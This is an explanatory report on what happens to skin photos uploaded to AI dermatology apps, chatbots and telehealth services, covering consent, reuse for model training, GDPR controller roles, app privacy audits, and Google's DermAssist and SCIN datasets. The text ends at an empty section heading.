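# Skin Photos Uploaded to AI Health Apps: Consent, Reuse for Training and Limits on Advertising

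## What happens to a skin photo after it is uploaded?

AI skin apps take a photograph of a mole, a rash or a patch of acne and return a likely condition, a risk level or treatment advice. Some use a classifier, a model built to sort skin images by condition or level of risk. Others send the picture to a general-purpose AI model like those behind ChatGPT. People also send skin photos directly to general chatbots, and to telehealth companies, where a clinician looks at them. The picture usually leaves the phone, and what happens to it then depends on who receives it, what that company has promised and which country's law applies.

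The market for skin apps is large but hard to measure. *Mobile Applications in Dermatology From 2013 to 2025* (Kamel, Ziogaite and colleagues, 2025) counted 474 dermatology apps in the Apple and Google stores, up from 229 in a similar count in 2013. Of the 474, 176 (37.1%) advertised AI features, but the researchers relied on store descriptions and did not download the apps. Their search terms ranged from "melanoma" to "glowy skin", and the total includes 85 apps that look up products and ingredients. The app with the most reviews is a photo editor. The 101 apps for skin analysis and 51 for self-diagnosis or tracking are closer to what someone with a worrying mole might use, though not all of them use AI. *Digital Skin Care*, by The Medical Futurist, cites a 2017 study that found 526 apps, more than the 2025 total, probably because its researchers defined the category differently.

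Chatbots reach far more people than any skin app. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for health and that 25% of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms. A few months earlier, the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% had used them for health in the past year. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week (Fortune, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, 2026). By July, the company's figure had passed 300 million (the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health*, 2026).

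None of these figures counts skin photos. The closest is KFF's finding that 41% of those who use AI for health, or 13% of all adults, have uploaded personal medical information, but the poll's examples were test results and doctor's notes. Of those who had uploaded such information, 65% told KFF they were concerned about its privacy.

How much that should worry a user depends on the photo. A close-up of a forearm is rarely embarrassing, but acne apps request a photo of the whole face, and a photo of a groin rash is intimate and may suggest a sexually transmitted infection. In the Pew survey, 18% of adults said they use chatbots for health matters they are uncomfortable talking about, and photos of those matters are presumably the ones they would least like a stranger to see. Parents also photograph their children's rashes, and a child cannot judge what the upload involves.

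### One mole, step by step

The Dutch company SkinVision, for example, makes an app that checks skin spots for signs of cancer. It claims more than 3 million users and 6 million checks. The March 2026 version of its *Privacy Policy* describes what happens to an uploaded photo in more detail than most such policies do.

When a user photographs a mole on her back, the picture is stored on her phone and in any cloud service that backs up her photo library. A phone camera normally records the time and the phone model in the image file, along with the coordinates if location is switched on. An app can remove these details before upload, but she would have no easy way to tell whether it had.

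The app then links the photo to other information about her. To open an account, she gave her name, date of birth and email address; a Dutch user must also give a citizen service number or an insurance number. She marked the mole's place on a body map, and may have added a comment and filled in quizzes about her skin type and her risk. The app also collects her IP address, location details, device data and a record of the screens she opened. From all this, SkinVision could learn who she is, roughly where she is and how much reason she has to fear skin cancer, whereas a stranger could learn very little from the photo of the mole alone.

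The SkinVision app encrypts everything it sends, so the phone network operator can tell which server the user contacted but cannot see the photo. The data go to servers in Ireland, with backups in France, though SkinVision also allows for providers outside the European Union. It keeps its database with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, so Amazon owns the machines that hold the user's records. SkinVision also encrypts the stored data and keeps account details separate from images, which makes it harder for someone who breaks into one store to match a name to a photo.

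The software then runs a finished model on her photo, a step called inference. It converts the picture into a grid of numbers and uses them to calculate a score for how closely the spot resembles cancerous ones. It then compares the score with a cut-off to determine what advice to give her. This gives SkinVision an assessment of her health, which may be more sensitive than the photo itself.

The result appears in the app, and SkinVision may follow up by email or text message. Two contractors, SendGrid and Twilio, deliver those messages, so they hold the email addresses or phone numbers of people who use a skin cancer app, and possibly some indication of their results.

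People may look at the photo too. At SkinVision, in-house experts and dermatologists check photos for quality and contact the user if they notice something that needs another look. This human check is probably good for the user's health. Employees or outside consultants, bound to confidentiality, may also review images for research and testing.

Other companies receive parts of the record, but not the photo. Braze, a marketing and customer support tool, gets data on what users do in the app. Branch.io gets tracking data when someone follows a link from SkinVision or an insurer, and a weather service gets the user's location so that the app can show the local UV index. SkinVision states that it never uses health data for marketing, and users can switch off much of the tracking. But the fact that someone has a skin cancer app on their phone still reveals something about them. Insurers that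 offer the app normally receive only aggregated, anonymised data, though SkinVision may pass on names, dates of birth and insurance numbers where the law or a contract requires it. If a safety problem arises, medical device rules may require SkinVision to share health data with its local representative in a country such as Australia or the United Kingdom.

### Why an app can work without keeping the photo

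Inference, the step that produces a result from a photo, does not change the model. The software calculates the result from the photo and the model's parameters, the many numbers that earlier training fixed. It then no longer needs the photo, so the developer can delete it within seconds without affecting the service the next user gets.

According to GlowUp AI's *Privacy Policy*, a face photo goes into temporary storage while an outside service analyses it, and the developer deletes it straight afterwards, leaving only scores and labels such as "acne" or "dark spots" on the user's phone. These labels are still information about the user's health. The skin diary app Clarify finds the position of the face on the iPhone itself, to help the user line up each selfie, but then sends the picture to OpenAI for skin analysis, according to its *Privacy Policy*.

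Companies keep photos for several reasons. SkinVision stores them so that users can compare a mole with how it looked months ago, which is a real medical benefit, and so that it can run quality checks. Another reason is training, which means adjusting a model's parameters using a collection of photos, usually paired with diagnoses. Training begins with the same calculation as inference. The software then compares ŷ with y, the diagnosis from a doctor or a biopsy, and shifts θ slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of photos, often many times, so the developer needs the pictures for longer than a few seconds.

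A photo with a confirmed diagnosis is much more useful for training an algorithm than a photo alone, which is why the SkinVision app invites users to upload the laboratory report if a doctor has removed the spot. SkinVision says the report will not affect the user's own results. It uses the reports to develop its algorithm and monitor the safety of its product.

Developers have good reason to want more such pairs. A Northwestern Medicine study published on December 1, 2026, tested ten skin cancer apps on photos from nearly 200 patients. None met the accuracy benchmarks for both catching suspicious spots and clearing harmless ones, and one missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas, as ABC News reported in *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). Developers can hardly fix such faults without photos, though more photos would not fix all of them.

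People upload a photo to a mole checker to get an answer about a mole, so training an AI on that photo is a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one they uploaded it for. By contrast, people who contribute skin images to SCIN, a Google Research project, know they are adding to a dataset and consent to Google using and sharing their de-identified pictures. SkinVision's help page says that anonymised data may be used to improve its AI "with your consent", but under its full policy, uploading a photo counts as consent to research and testing. Whether that is enough is a legal question, and whether a photo can really be made anonymous is partly a technical one.

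### Who receives the photo

SkinVision is a specialist skin app: one company designs the service, runs the model and keeps the pictures. Other routes spread the photo differently.

A telehealth company sends the photo to a clinician, who may be independent of the company. Miiskin, for instance, connects patients with independent dermatologists and states that it does not practise medicine. Outside pharmacies fill the prescriptions. A pharmacy may never receive the photo, but a prescription for acne or herpes cream reveals much of what it showed. Several parties can also be involved when a hospital uses AI. At ESNEFT, an English hospital trust, the skin assessment report goes to the trust and the patient's family doctor. The AI company, Skin Analytics, may review the case for quality and asks separately for consent to use the data in research. In the United States, a clinician's involvement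 also matters legally because the health privacy law HIPAA covers health providers and their contractors but not most consumer apps.

A general chatbot receives the photo as part of a conversation. The company that runs the chatbot also runs the model, and it may already hold months of the user's messages about work, family and money. Since July 2026, American ChatGPT users have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). So a photo of a rash that would reveal little by itself can end up in the same account as a list of the user's diagnoses and medicines.

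Some small apps have no model of their own and send each photo to another company's model. Their users may not realise that a second company is involved. EasyGlow, a skincare app, sends OpenAI the selfie together with the user's skin type, age range, skin concerns, goals and budget, and warns that OpenAI may keep the image for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Skin AI Checker sends photos to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The app's developer runs no servers that store personal data and tells users that deleting the app therefore erases everything permanently. Deleting the app does erase the data on the phone, but users must rely on the developer's description of Anthropic's terms to know what happens to photos sent there.

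Sometimes a photo passes through more than one outside company. The *Privacy Policy* of one face-scanning app lists OpenAI as the only outside service that processes face images, but also states in the same passage that the images are sent through OpenRouter, a company that relays requests to other firms' models.

### Who is responsible for it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), like the United Kingdom's version of it, divides these companies into controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor is a contractor that handles the data on the controller's instructions. SkinVision is the controller of the mole photo because it decided to collect the photo, what to do with it and how long to keep it. Amazon, which stores the database on SkinVision's behalf, is a processor. As the controller, SkinVision must have a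 legal ground for using the photo and must respond if the user asks to see it or have it deleted.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) that a company's role depends more on what it does with the data than on what a contract calls it. The *Privacy Policy* of AI SkinSync, another selfie app, describes OpenAI as a processor acting on the developer's behalf. That description fits as long as OpenAI only analyses the photo and sends back the answer. If OpenAI decided to train its own models on the photo, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal ground. When someone uploads the same selfie directly to ChatGPT, no app developer is involved, and OpenAI is a controller from the start.

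Two organisations can also share the role of controller. SkinVision (2026) refers to "Joint Controller provisions" in its agreement with clinics that use its product, so SkinVision and the clinic may both be answerable for a patient's photo.

The legal meaning of "third party" can mislead ordinary readers. In SkinAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the developer promises not to share photos with third parties, then says a few lines later that it uses Anthropic's Claude to analyze them. These statements can both be true under the GDPR, because its definition of "third party" excludes processors. A company can therefore send every photo it receives to a contractor acting as its processor and still be legally correct in saying that no third party gets them, even though most people would see a contradiction.

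## What do skin apps disclose about keeping and reusing photos?

Most skin apps tell users much less than SkinVision does. Since 2021, three research teams have reviewed apps on the market and recorded what developers disclosed about photos and privacy. All three found large gaps, though they looked at different apps and asked different questions.

### Three audits

*Digital skin imaging applications, part II* (Sun, Kentley and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest search. In January and February 2021, three reviewers searched the Apple and Google stores for words such as "mole", "acne" and "rash", and ran web searches for online dermatology services. They kept products that let someone take or upload a skin photo for a medical reason. That left 191 phone apps, websites and desktop programs for patients, clinics or hospitals, of which only 44 offered an AI diagnosis.

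The reviewers then tried the products, counting one as asking for consent only if the user had to act, such as by ticking a box or clicking "Yes", at sign-up or before sending a photo. By that test, 45% asked for consent to use the photos. Fewer than 10% clearly described how they would store and handle them. So more than 60 products asked people to agree without clearly explaining what would happen to their photos. Actual practice may have been somewhat better, because the reviewers may have missed consent screens they could not reach in the 70 products that were paid, had features behind a paywall or were sold only to organisations.

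In a 2024 *JAMA Dermatology* review, Wongvibulsin and colleagues looked only at apps with AI features. They searched the American app stores in November and December 2023 and found 391 different apps, according to AJMC's *AI Dermatology Mobile Apps Have Critical Efficacy, Safety Gaps, Review Says* (2024). After they removed non-medical apps, apps without AI and a few other groups, 41 remained. The developers of 12 stated that they did not store users' photos, the developers of 16 stated that they did, and users of the other 13 could not find out whether their photos were stored.

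For 19 of the 41 apps, the reviewers found no details about what developers did with users' photos. Developers of 20 apps said they used photos to produce the user's result, and developers of 12 said they used them for research and further development, with some apps in both groups. Those 12 apps are 29% of the total, but more than half of the 22 apps with any explanation. The true share of apps whose developers reused photos could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 19 apps without details did so, to 76%, if all of them did. This range assumes that the other developers described their practices fully. For 24 apps, the reviewers also found no information about the data used to develop the AI, so outsiders could not tell whether it included earlier customers' photos.

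The most recent audit, published in July 2026, comes from an AI task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV). Sangers and colleagues searched the app stores of 44 European countries in January 2024 and selected 420 dermatology apps, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026). Only 10% of the apps stated that they complied with the GDPR. This is weak evidence about photos, because the GDPR applies whether or not a developer mentions it, and many of the 420 were calculators, disease guides and teaching apps that may never handle a picture.

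The team's second search, in May 2026, is more useful here because it covered only AI apps that check for skin cancer. Of the 38 apps it found, 87% gave some information about data privacy. However, only 37% described how users consent to commercial use of their data, according to an earlier article in the same magazine, *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026). At least 19 apps therefore gave privacy information that left this out. Some of their developers may have nothing to describe because they make no commercial use of the data, but users cannot tell them apart from developers who reuse photos without saying so. The reviewers often could not tell either, because most developers did not answer their requests for documents and the reviewers had to rely mainly on store descriptions and public websites.

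The three audits don't show whether disclosure has improved, because the 2021 and 2026 figures measure different things. In 2021, fewer than 10% of products explained what happened to photos, and in 2026, 87% gave privacy information. Sun and colleagues looked for a clear account of how a developer stores and handles photos, whereas an app could meet the 2026 criterion with general information about privacy. The 2021 sample also included hospital software and ordinary telehealth services, while the 2026 sample consisted entirely of AI cancer checkers available in Europe. The market changes quickly too, and 17 of the 38 apps had been added since the January 2024 search. To find a trend, researchers would have to assess the same kind of app against the same criteria every year or two.

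The two older audits are best read as records of past practice. Sun and colleagues searched almost two years before ChatGPT came out, when a small developer could not simply send a selfie to OpenAI, as EasyGlow does now. Knowing whether an app "stores images" is less informative when a second company may also be storing them.

### Three current policies

The averages also don't show how differently companies treat the same kind of photo. VisualDx, SkinVision and Skin Analytics all use AI to assess skin photos and have published their positions on using them for training.

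VisualDx, an American company that makes diagnostic software mainly for clinicians, says it does not store or reuse patient images. It says the images never reach its servers and do not stay on the device after the analysis. The model apparently runs on the clinician's phone or tablet. The company uses its own image collection and public datasets to improve its AI.

VisualDx's promise not to receive users' photos is a strong one, because the company cannot leak photos it never had or later decide to train on them. VisualDx also shows that a developer can improve a model without its users' photos, although it still needs photos of other people. In its short statement, VisualDx does not explain how the people in its own collection agreed to that use. A drawback is that if the AI misjudges an unusual rash, VisualDx does not get the photo that might help it correct the error.

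SkinVision keeps photos, and it describes their use more broadly in its full policy than on its help page. On the help page, SkinVision says it uses photos "solely" for risk assessments and guidance, though it makes an exception for improving its AI with users' consent. In the full policy, it says it anonymises all photos stored on its servers and uses them to make its technology more accurate.

SkinVision's policy is unclear about whether someone can check a mole with the app and keep the photo out of its research. One clause treats an upload as consent, but under another, SkinVision "will ask for your consent" to anonymous use for research. The policy mentions a switch for tracking but none for research. Users who want to withdraw consent to the use of their health data have to contact the company, which will then stop providing the service. The app may well ask about research separately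 at sign-up, but from the policy alone, most readers would probably conclude that using SkinVision means contributing their photos.

After a user deletes her account, SkinVision keeps her photos in anonymous form, with no end date, for "medical, clinical and commercial research" and for testing. It keeps her personal information for 12 months, or longer if the law requires it, and then deletes it. It treats laboratory reports the same way as photos. If a user deletes a report she uploaded, SkinVision immediately removes whatever links it to her and keeps the rest.

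SkinVision's policy is also inconsistent about what the company shares with outside researchers. In the section on research consent, the company promises that partners such as the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam receive only aggregated, anonymised data. Elsewhere, the policy allows it to give research institutions pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name. Patients who join a formal clinical study get a separate consent form.

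The British company Skin Analytics takes a third approach. Its AI, DERM, has mostly reached patients through the National Health Service (NHS), but in June 2026 the company launched a version for ordinary smartphones, according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care*. The company had last updated its privacy policy six weeks earlier, on 5 May.

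Skin Analytics provides healthcare under a contract with the patient, but asks for separate consent to use uploaded images for "medical, clinical and commercial training and product development". On paper, a patient can refuse this reuse and still have her mole assessed, which is consistent with the separate research consent at the hospital trust ESNEFT. "Training" could mean teaching doctors as well as adjusting a model, but "product development" would cover work on the model in any case.

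Skin Analytics promises less anonymity than SkinVision does, though its promise may be easier to keep. It will anonymise or pseudonymise the images "where possible", and its staff may look at them. If a patient agrees, some of her photos could therefore still be traced to her.

A patient who refuses to let Skin Analytics train on her photo may not keep it out of use altogether. The company also reserves the right to anonymise personal information completely and keep using it, which, read literally, would include her photo. A patient who agrees to training can withdraw later, but earlier use of her photo remains lawful, and the company does not promise to undo that use. It sets no fixed date for deleting photos, and how long it keeps them depends on the rules for medical records and medical devices.

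### Comparing promises with what apps do

All of this is based on the companies' own statements. Readers of SkinVision's policy cannot tell whether the company deletes account details after 12 months, or how thoroughly it anonymises photos. A policy can also go out of date if a developer adds a new AI supplier and forgets to mention it.

The privacy labels in app stores do not solve this, because developers fill those in too. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) compared the policies of more than 6,000 Android apps of all kinds with their labels in Google's store. The two often disagreed, especially about sharing data with others, usually because the label left something out. Labels can still be informative. On the Apple label for its skin scanner, *AI Dermatologist*, Acina declares that it may use some data to track people across other companies' apps and websites. But that declaration does not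 cover how long Acina keeps users' photos.

Researchers learn more by examining the software. Stevenson and Das (2025), in *Your Doctor is Spying on You*, inspected 272 Android health apps and found that 26.1% requested the phone's precise location without disclosing it. This kind of inspection shows what an app can collect, but researchers have to run the app and record its traffic to find out what it sends.

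Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, compared the privacy policies of 25 popular mental health and life-coaching apps with the apps' code and network traffic. None was a skin app, but they are a fair comparison because people give them intimate material and many of the apps pass it to an AI model. In July and August 2026, the researchers searched each app's code for permissions and for trackers, which are pieces of other companies' code that report on users or on how the app is running. They then used the apps on a Samsung phone and recorded which servers it contacted. In the apps with a chatbot, they typed a made-up phrase, "PURPLE-CANARY-1234", and looked for it in the traffic.

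Of the 25 apps, 24 contained at least one tracker that the policy did not name. Among the 20 apps that the researchers could use without an access code from an employer or clinic, 18 had policies that left out at least half of the trackers. Not all of these trackers are sinister, since some only report crashes. Of the 21 apps that requested access to the camera or microphone, 11 had policies that failed to mention at least one of the two. An app may request a permission without using it, and the developer of one app, Noah, told the researchers that the app did not use the camera at all. SkinVision's policy looks good on trackers because it names more than a dozen outside services, though none of these studies compared that list with the app's code.

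The policies were vaguest about AI. Fourteen disclosed that outside AI companies processed users' data, but only five of those named the companies. The rest used phrases such as "AI services". The developers of four apps stated that they trained models on what users wrote, two ruled this out, and two more ruled it out only for some models. Another seven mentioned AI but didn't state whether they trained models on users' writing. If skin apps have similar policies, many users cannot find out from them whether their photos are used for training.

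Some apps' traffic revealed details that their policies had left out. A coaching app called Rocky sent the text of each coaching message straight from the phone to an Amazon service that turned it into speech, and stored the recordings with Amazon. Its policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech. The journaling app Rosebud named three AI suppliers in its policy, but the app also downloaded a list of the models it used, which included one from Google. After the researchers wrote to the developers in November 2026, the wellness app Hapday's developers updated its policy to name its AI suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

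Traffic recording has serious limits, however. For 12 of the 20 apps, Georgiou and colleagues could see where the data went but could not decrypt them. In five of the others, they traced the made-up phrase to the developer's own servers but could not follow it further. If a skin app uploads a photo to its developer's server, the developer might delete it immediately, forward it to OpenAI or keep it for training, and the traffic from the phone would look the same in each case. An outsider could therefore test VisualDx's promise that photos never reach its servers, but not SkinVision's promise to anonymise the photos it keeps.

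A much larger study, *Bad Diagnosis* (Myers, De Carli and colleagues, 2026), examined what health apps show when they first open. The researchers collected 10,688 free Android health apps in spring 2024 and tried to run them on test phones. They captured the screen 12 seconds after each launch and searched it for consent language. Of the 3,599 apps that ran properly, only 253 (7%) showed any.

The 7% figure may understate how many apps ask for consent, because the researchers stopped before creating an account and would have missed a consent box shown at sign-up or just before a photo upload. Sun and colleagues counted those boxes, which may explain much of the gap between their 45% and the 7% here. An app that collects nothing when it opens does not need consent at that moment, and of the 3,346 apps without a consent screen, the researchers caught only a few hundred collecting an identifier.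 Myers and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the missing screens a direct violation of rules such as the GDPR.

The researchers also checked whether apps collected identifiers that their consent text did not mention. Of the 253 apps that showed a consent screen, 18 did, and the identifier was nearly always the advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Developers who ask for consent therefore seem mostly to keep to what they asked for, but the test covered only the first few minutes and nine identifiers, which did not include photos.

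Users and outside researchers can't inspect a company's servers, but a health service that buys an AI tool can require access to the company's records in the contract. Privacy International's *Is Your Doctor an App Now?*, published with C-HELP and the patient group Just Treatment on 26 November 2026, examined how India, Indonesia, Thailand and the United Kingdom assess digital tools that private companies supply for public healthcare. It covers such tools in general rather than skin photos. The three groups want more thorough assessments that protect patients' privacy and rights as well as their safety. Such assessments would cover tools like DERM, which English hospitals already use.

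## What did Google promise users of its skin tool?

People who use a consumer skin tool have no such contract and depend on what the company promises. Google made a fairly clear promise in May 2021, when it previewed a web tool known as DermAssist. Users would photograph a skin, hair or nail problem from three angles and answer questions about skin type, symptoms and how long the problem had lasted. A classifier covering 288 conditions would then list possible matches, according to Google's *Using AI to help find answers to common skin conditions*.

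Google said it would not use uploaded images to target advertising and would save them for training only with users' explicit consent, according to the technology news site Verdict. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Google debuts AI-powered app to help consumers identify common skin conditions* that users could save their results, delete them or donate them to Google's research. Google left all of this out of its own announcement, so most people who heard of the promise probably did so through reporters.

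### What the promise covered

Verdict reported that Google would keep the uploaded images away from its advertising business. Peggy Bui, a doctor and product manager at Google Health, put it more broadly, telling Fierce Healthcare that "Google doesn't use the data to target ads". Her wording would presumably cover the user's answers and the list of conditions as well as the photo. This matters because the words "possible psoriasis" are more useful to an advertiser than a photo of a scaly elbow.

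Even the broader wording applied only to data in the tool. Google expected people to research their results further, and someone whose list began with psoriasis might well search Google for it. An ad for a psoriasis treatment could then appear because of the search term alone. In its answers to people who contribute photos to its SCIN dataset, Google says that ads depend on the content of a query, such as "psoriasis images", and not on information about anyone's health. Google could therefore have kept its promise even if a user saw psoriasis ads minutes after the tool suggested the condition.

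Google promised not to save images for training without consent, but this did not commit it to deleting all other images. Lovett, in *Google gives a sneak peek into its new AI dermatology assistant*, reported that users could choose to save, delete or donate their data "with the exception of the regulatory requirements". That exception may have been reasonable because the tool had a CE mark as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class in Europe. Device makers there must follow up safety problems, which is hard to do without records. But Lovett's article doesn't specify which data Google would have to keep or for how long, and a user who chose to delete their data would not have known whether a copy remained.

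Google's plan handled consent better than SkinVision's policy, which treats an upload as agreement to research. DermAssist users could refuse to donate and still get their results. It is less clear what donors would have agreed to. Bui spoke of helping "with the model's accuracy", but Lovett also mentioned donating data for research, which could cover far more than one skin tool. It is also unclear from the reports whether donors could change their minds. Google planned to de-identify donated cases, so it might not have been able to find a particular person's photos later.

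Google also did not say how long any of these commitments would last. If it changed its policy, the users most exposed would be those whose photos it still held, so the option to delete may have mattered more to a cautious user than the promise about ads.

### What became of DermAssist

Few people may ever have had the chance to rely on the promise. Google hoped to start a pilot later in 2021. MedCity News (2021) expected it in the United States, whereas Fierce Healthcare reported a planned launch in other countries. The overview *Ethics of AI in Medicine* states that Google released the app to patients in Europe that year. That may be too strong, because the CE mark, which the overview describes as a form of self-certification, allowed Google to offer the tool in Europe but doesn't show that it did so widely. Two years later, Tech Brew's *Google wants to help you ID that weird rash with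 AI* (2023) reported that the tool was still being tested and was not available in the United States.

Google has since abandoned it. On an undated page, *Transforming healthcare with AI*, the company describes DermAssist as "no longer in development".

Google is still researching similar tools. In *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, Sayres and Liu (2026) describe a study in which 110 people consented to try a research app on their own skin problems. In a larger experiment, Google's researchers showed 2,345 survey participants de-identified photos and medical histories from past cases and asked them to imagine that the cases were their own. A patient's photo can therefore be shown to many strangers even when nobody is using it to train a model.

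### Where Google got its training photos

Google's promise applied to future users, but the company had already built the model with other people's photos. In its 2021 announcement, Google described de-identified data that included "around 65,000 images and case data of diagnosed skin conditions", millions of curated images of skin concerns and thousands of examples of healthy skin. It did not say where any of the data came from.

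The clinical images can be traced with reasonable confidence. Google's announcement cites a study in *Nature Medicine* as the first demonstration of its approach, and *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is an earlier version of that study. The researchers developed the model on 56,134 images from 14,021 cases and tested it on another 14,883 images from 3,756 cases. The total is about 71,000 images rather than 65,000, so Google may have used a somewhat different selection for the later tool. HealthExec's *From the Googleplex comes a free AI tool for skin diagnostics* also connects the 2021 tool with more than 16,000 clinical cases, close to the size of this collection.

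The cases came from a teledermatology service that worked with 17 clinical sites in two American states. From 2010 to 2018, medical assistants and nurses there photographed patients with Canon cameras and iPad Minis so that a dermatologist elsewhere could advise on treatment. Google's researchers received the photos, along with details such as age and medical history, after identifiers were removed under a HIPAA standard. Dermatologists in the United States and India then labelled the cases, and up to 29 of them reviewed a single case in the development set.

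Liu and colleagues do not mention asking these patients for consent in the main text or methods of their paper. They report that an ethics board, Advarra, found the study exempt from further review under federal research rules. Such exemptions are common for research on existing, de-identified records and do not suggest that anyone broke the law. The clinics may also have had patients sign a general research form, but the paper gives no sign that anyone asked them whether Google could use their photos. A patient photographed in 2010 could hardly have expected the photos to help build a consumer product.

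Some hospitals ask patients for permission. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* used photos from Stanford patients who had agreed in writing to de-identified research use of their health records. That gives patients more say, but they agreed as part of Stanford's general procedure for authorising treatment, when AI research was probably not their main concern.

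The origin of the millions of curated images is less clear, because Google did not say in its announcement who took them, who selected them or whether the people in them knew they were being used. If "millions" means at least two million, the clinical images made up no more than about 3% of the skin pictures Google used.

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more training cases but that the gains shrank after about 10,000, so another thousand clinic photos like those Google already had would probably have added little. But DermAssist's users would have donated pictures taken at home on their own phones, and some could have filled a serious gap in the data. Only 46 of the 16,530 training samples showed the darkest of six skin types, according to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*.

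Google has continued to train models on skin photos. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes a family of medical models whose image component was trained on de-identified dermatology pictures, among other medical data. A developer can use skin photos to train models long after it has dropped the product it first wanted them for.

### SCIN, a dataset built by asking

In March 2023, Google began to recruit volunteers for the Skin Condition Image Network, or SCIN, a dataset that anyone can download. Ward, Li and colleagues started with 100 skin, hair and nail conditions and drew up 3,000 search terms, including "heat bumps" and "mole with irregular border" (*Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, 2024). Google then showed ads to some of the American adults who searched for these terms on a phone.

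About 657,000 people saw an ad, 90,445 clicked on it and 5,749 completed a submission. After removing spam, duplicates and images that might show children or pornography, the researchers released 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions.

Only 6.4% of those who clicked contributed. The rest didn't necessarily object to sharing their photos, and some were probably just curious or lost interest before the end. But asking people for photos takes effort. Eight months of advertising produced about a seventh as many images as Google's researchers had obtained from the teledermatology service. Volunteers did send photos that clinics rarely have. Of the contributors who reported how long they'd had the problem, 54% had noticed it within the past week, often before they would have seen a doctor.

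Google told contributors much more about reuse than most skin apps do. Contributors reviewed an informed consent agreement and accepted it through a Google account, according to Google's recruitment page. They could then send up to three photos, and questions about age, sex, race and symptoms were optional. Their consent covers keeping, using and sharing the de-identified material, according to Google's answers to contributors. Before release, Google could use the material only for quality checks and preparation. After release, it has the same access as everyone else and may use the photos for its own research and products.

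Other companies may also use the photos commercially, and contributors receive no payment. Google already offers developers two SCIN photos as sample inputs in the instructions for MedSigLIP, a medical image model.

Contributors cannot take their photos back. Google separates each submission from the contributor's account as soon as it arrives, which makes the contributor harder to identify but also prevents Google from finding and deleting the images later. Even if Google could delete them, other people may already have downloaded copies.

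Google therefore had to put most protections for contributors in place before release. Trained contractors covered faces, tattoos and recognisable landmarks, then checked each image again. Ward and colleagues used partly automated tools to mask text in the pictures, removed hidden file data such as the time and place of the photo, and grouped ages into ten-year bands. If fewer than ten people shared a revealing combination of details, the researchers hid those details or merged them into a larger group. They also ran a reverse image search and excluded photos with near-identical copies online, since a match on a social media page could identify the person. Contributors were warned not to post the same pictures elsewhere.

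Some risk of identification remains, and Google told contributors so. When Google released the dataset, Rao (2024) wrote in *SCIN*, "Perfect image de-identification can never be guaranteed". The licence bans attempts to identify contributors, but Google has no practical way to supervise everyone who downloads the files. Being identified could have serious consequences for some people, because the form listed "Genitalia / Groin" among the body parts and the pornography filter was designed to keep medically relevant images.

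Google was less clear about age. Contributors had to be adults and could not submit photos for anyone else, yet Google also told them that the dataset would include "people of all ages". Given these rules and the filter for images of children, it presumably meant adults of all ages, but a parent with a photo of a child's rash could easily have misread the phrase.

### The same photo in Lens, Photos and Gemini

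Google users can still get a list of visual matches for a rash, but without DermAssist's promise about donation. In *8 ways Google Lens can help make your life easier*, Wang (2023) announced that Lens, Google's visual search tool, could now search for skin conditions. Lens looks for similar images on the public web. Google says the search is not a medical analysis and the feature is unrelated to DermAssist.

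Whether Google keeps a photo searched with Lens depends mainly on account settings. If the user is signed in and "Save Media" is on, Google saves the image to her Search Services History. Google is introducing these settings gradually, so some people still have an older control called Web & App Activity. Users can separately choose to donate image searches to help improve Google's services, an option closer to the choice planned for DermAssist. But a user may have turned on "Save Media" for another purpose, such as identifying a plant, long before she searched a photo of a rash.

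Google warns in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that if someone uses Lens to search a picture from Google Photos, the results may become part of a Search history that "may be used for ads".

A photo of eczema won't necessarily lead to eczema ads. Google says it prohibits personalised ads based on sensitive categories, and its *Frequently asked questions* about health products states that the company does not use people's health data to target ads. The answer does not define health data, so a user cannot tell from it whether a rash in her Search history counts, or only records in a health product such as Fitbit.

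Google Photos has stricter rules, which matter even to people who never meant to share a skin photo with Google, because a phone may automatically back up a picture taken for another app. Google says it never uses personal data in Photos for ads unless the user makes the data available to another service that supports ads. A user can do this by turning on Personal Intelligence in Search, a personalisation feature, and connecting it to Photos. Search may then use some of the data it can access to personalise content, "including ads". The user has to choose this connection, but she may do so to get better search results without thinking about the mole photos in her library.

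The rule on training has a similar gap. Google promises not to train generative AI models outside Photos on personal data in Photos, which leaves it free to use that data to train models within Photos and models that aren't generative. If a user connects Photos to another Google service, Google still won't train those outside models directly on her pictures, but it may train on "summaries, inferences, and generated media" based on the pictures. Google gives no medical example, but a summary showing that someone has had a rash since March would reveal more than many of the photos it was based on.

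Ask Photos lets users ask questions about their own photo library, such as "When did the mole on my back first appear?", and human reviewers may read some of these questions. Google says that it first takes steps such as disconnecting the question from the user's account, and that it does not include the photos. Users can turn this review off.

When a user uploads a picture from Google Photos to Gemini, Google's chatbot, the Gemini Apps Privacy Notice governs what happens to it there, instead of the rules for Photos. If the user connects their Photos library to Gemini, the chatbot may also share information from it with other Google services and outside companies to carry out the user's requests. Those recipients handle the information under their own policies.

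## What makes consent explicit?

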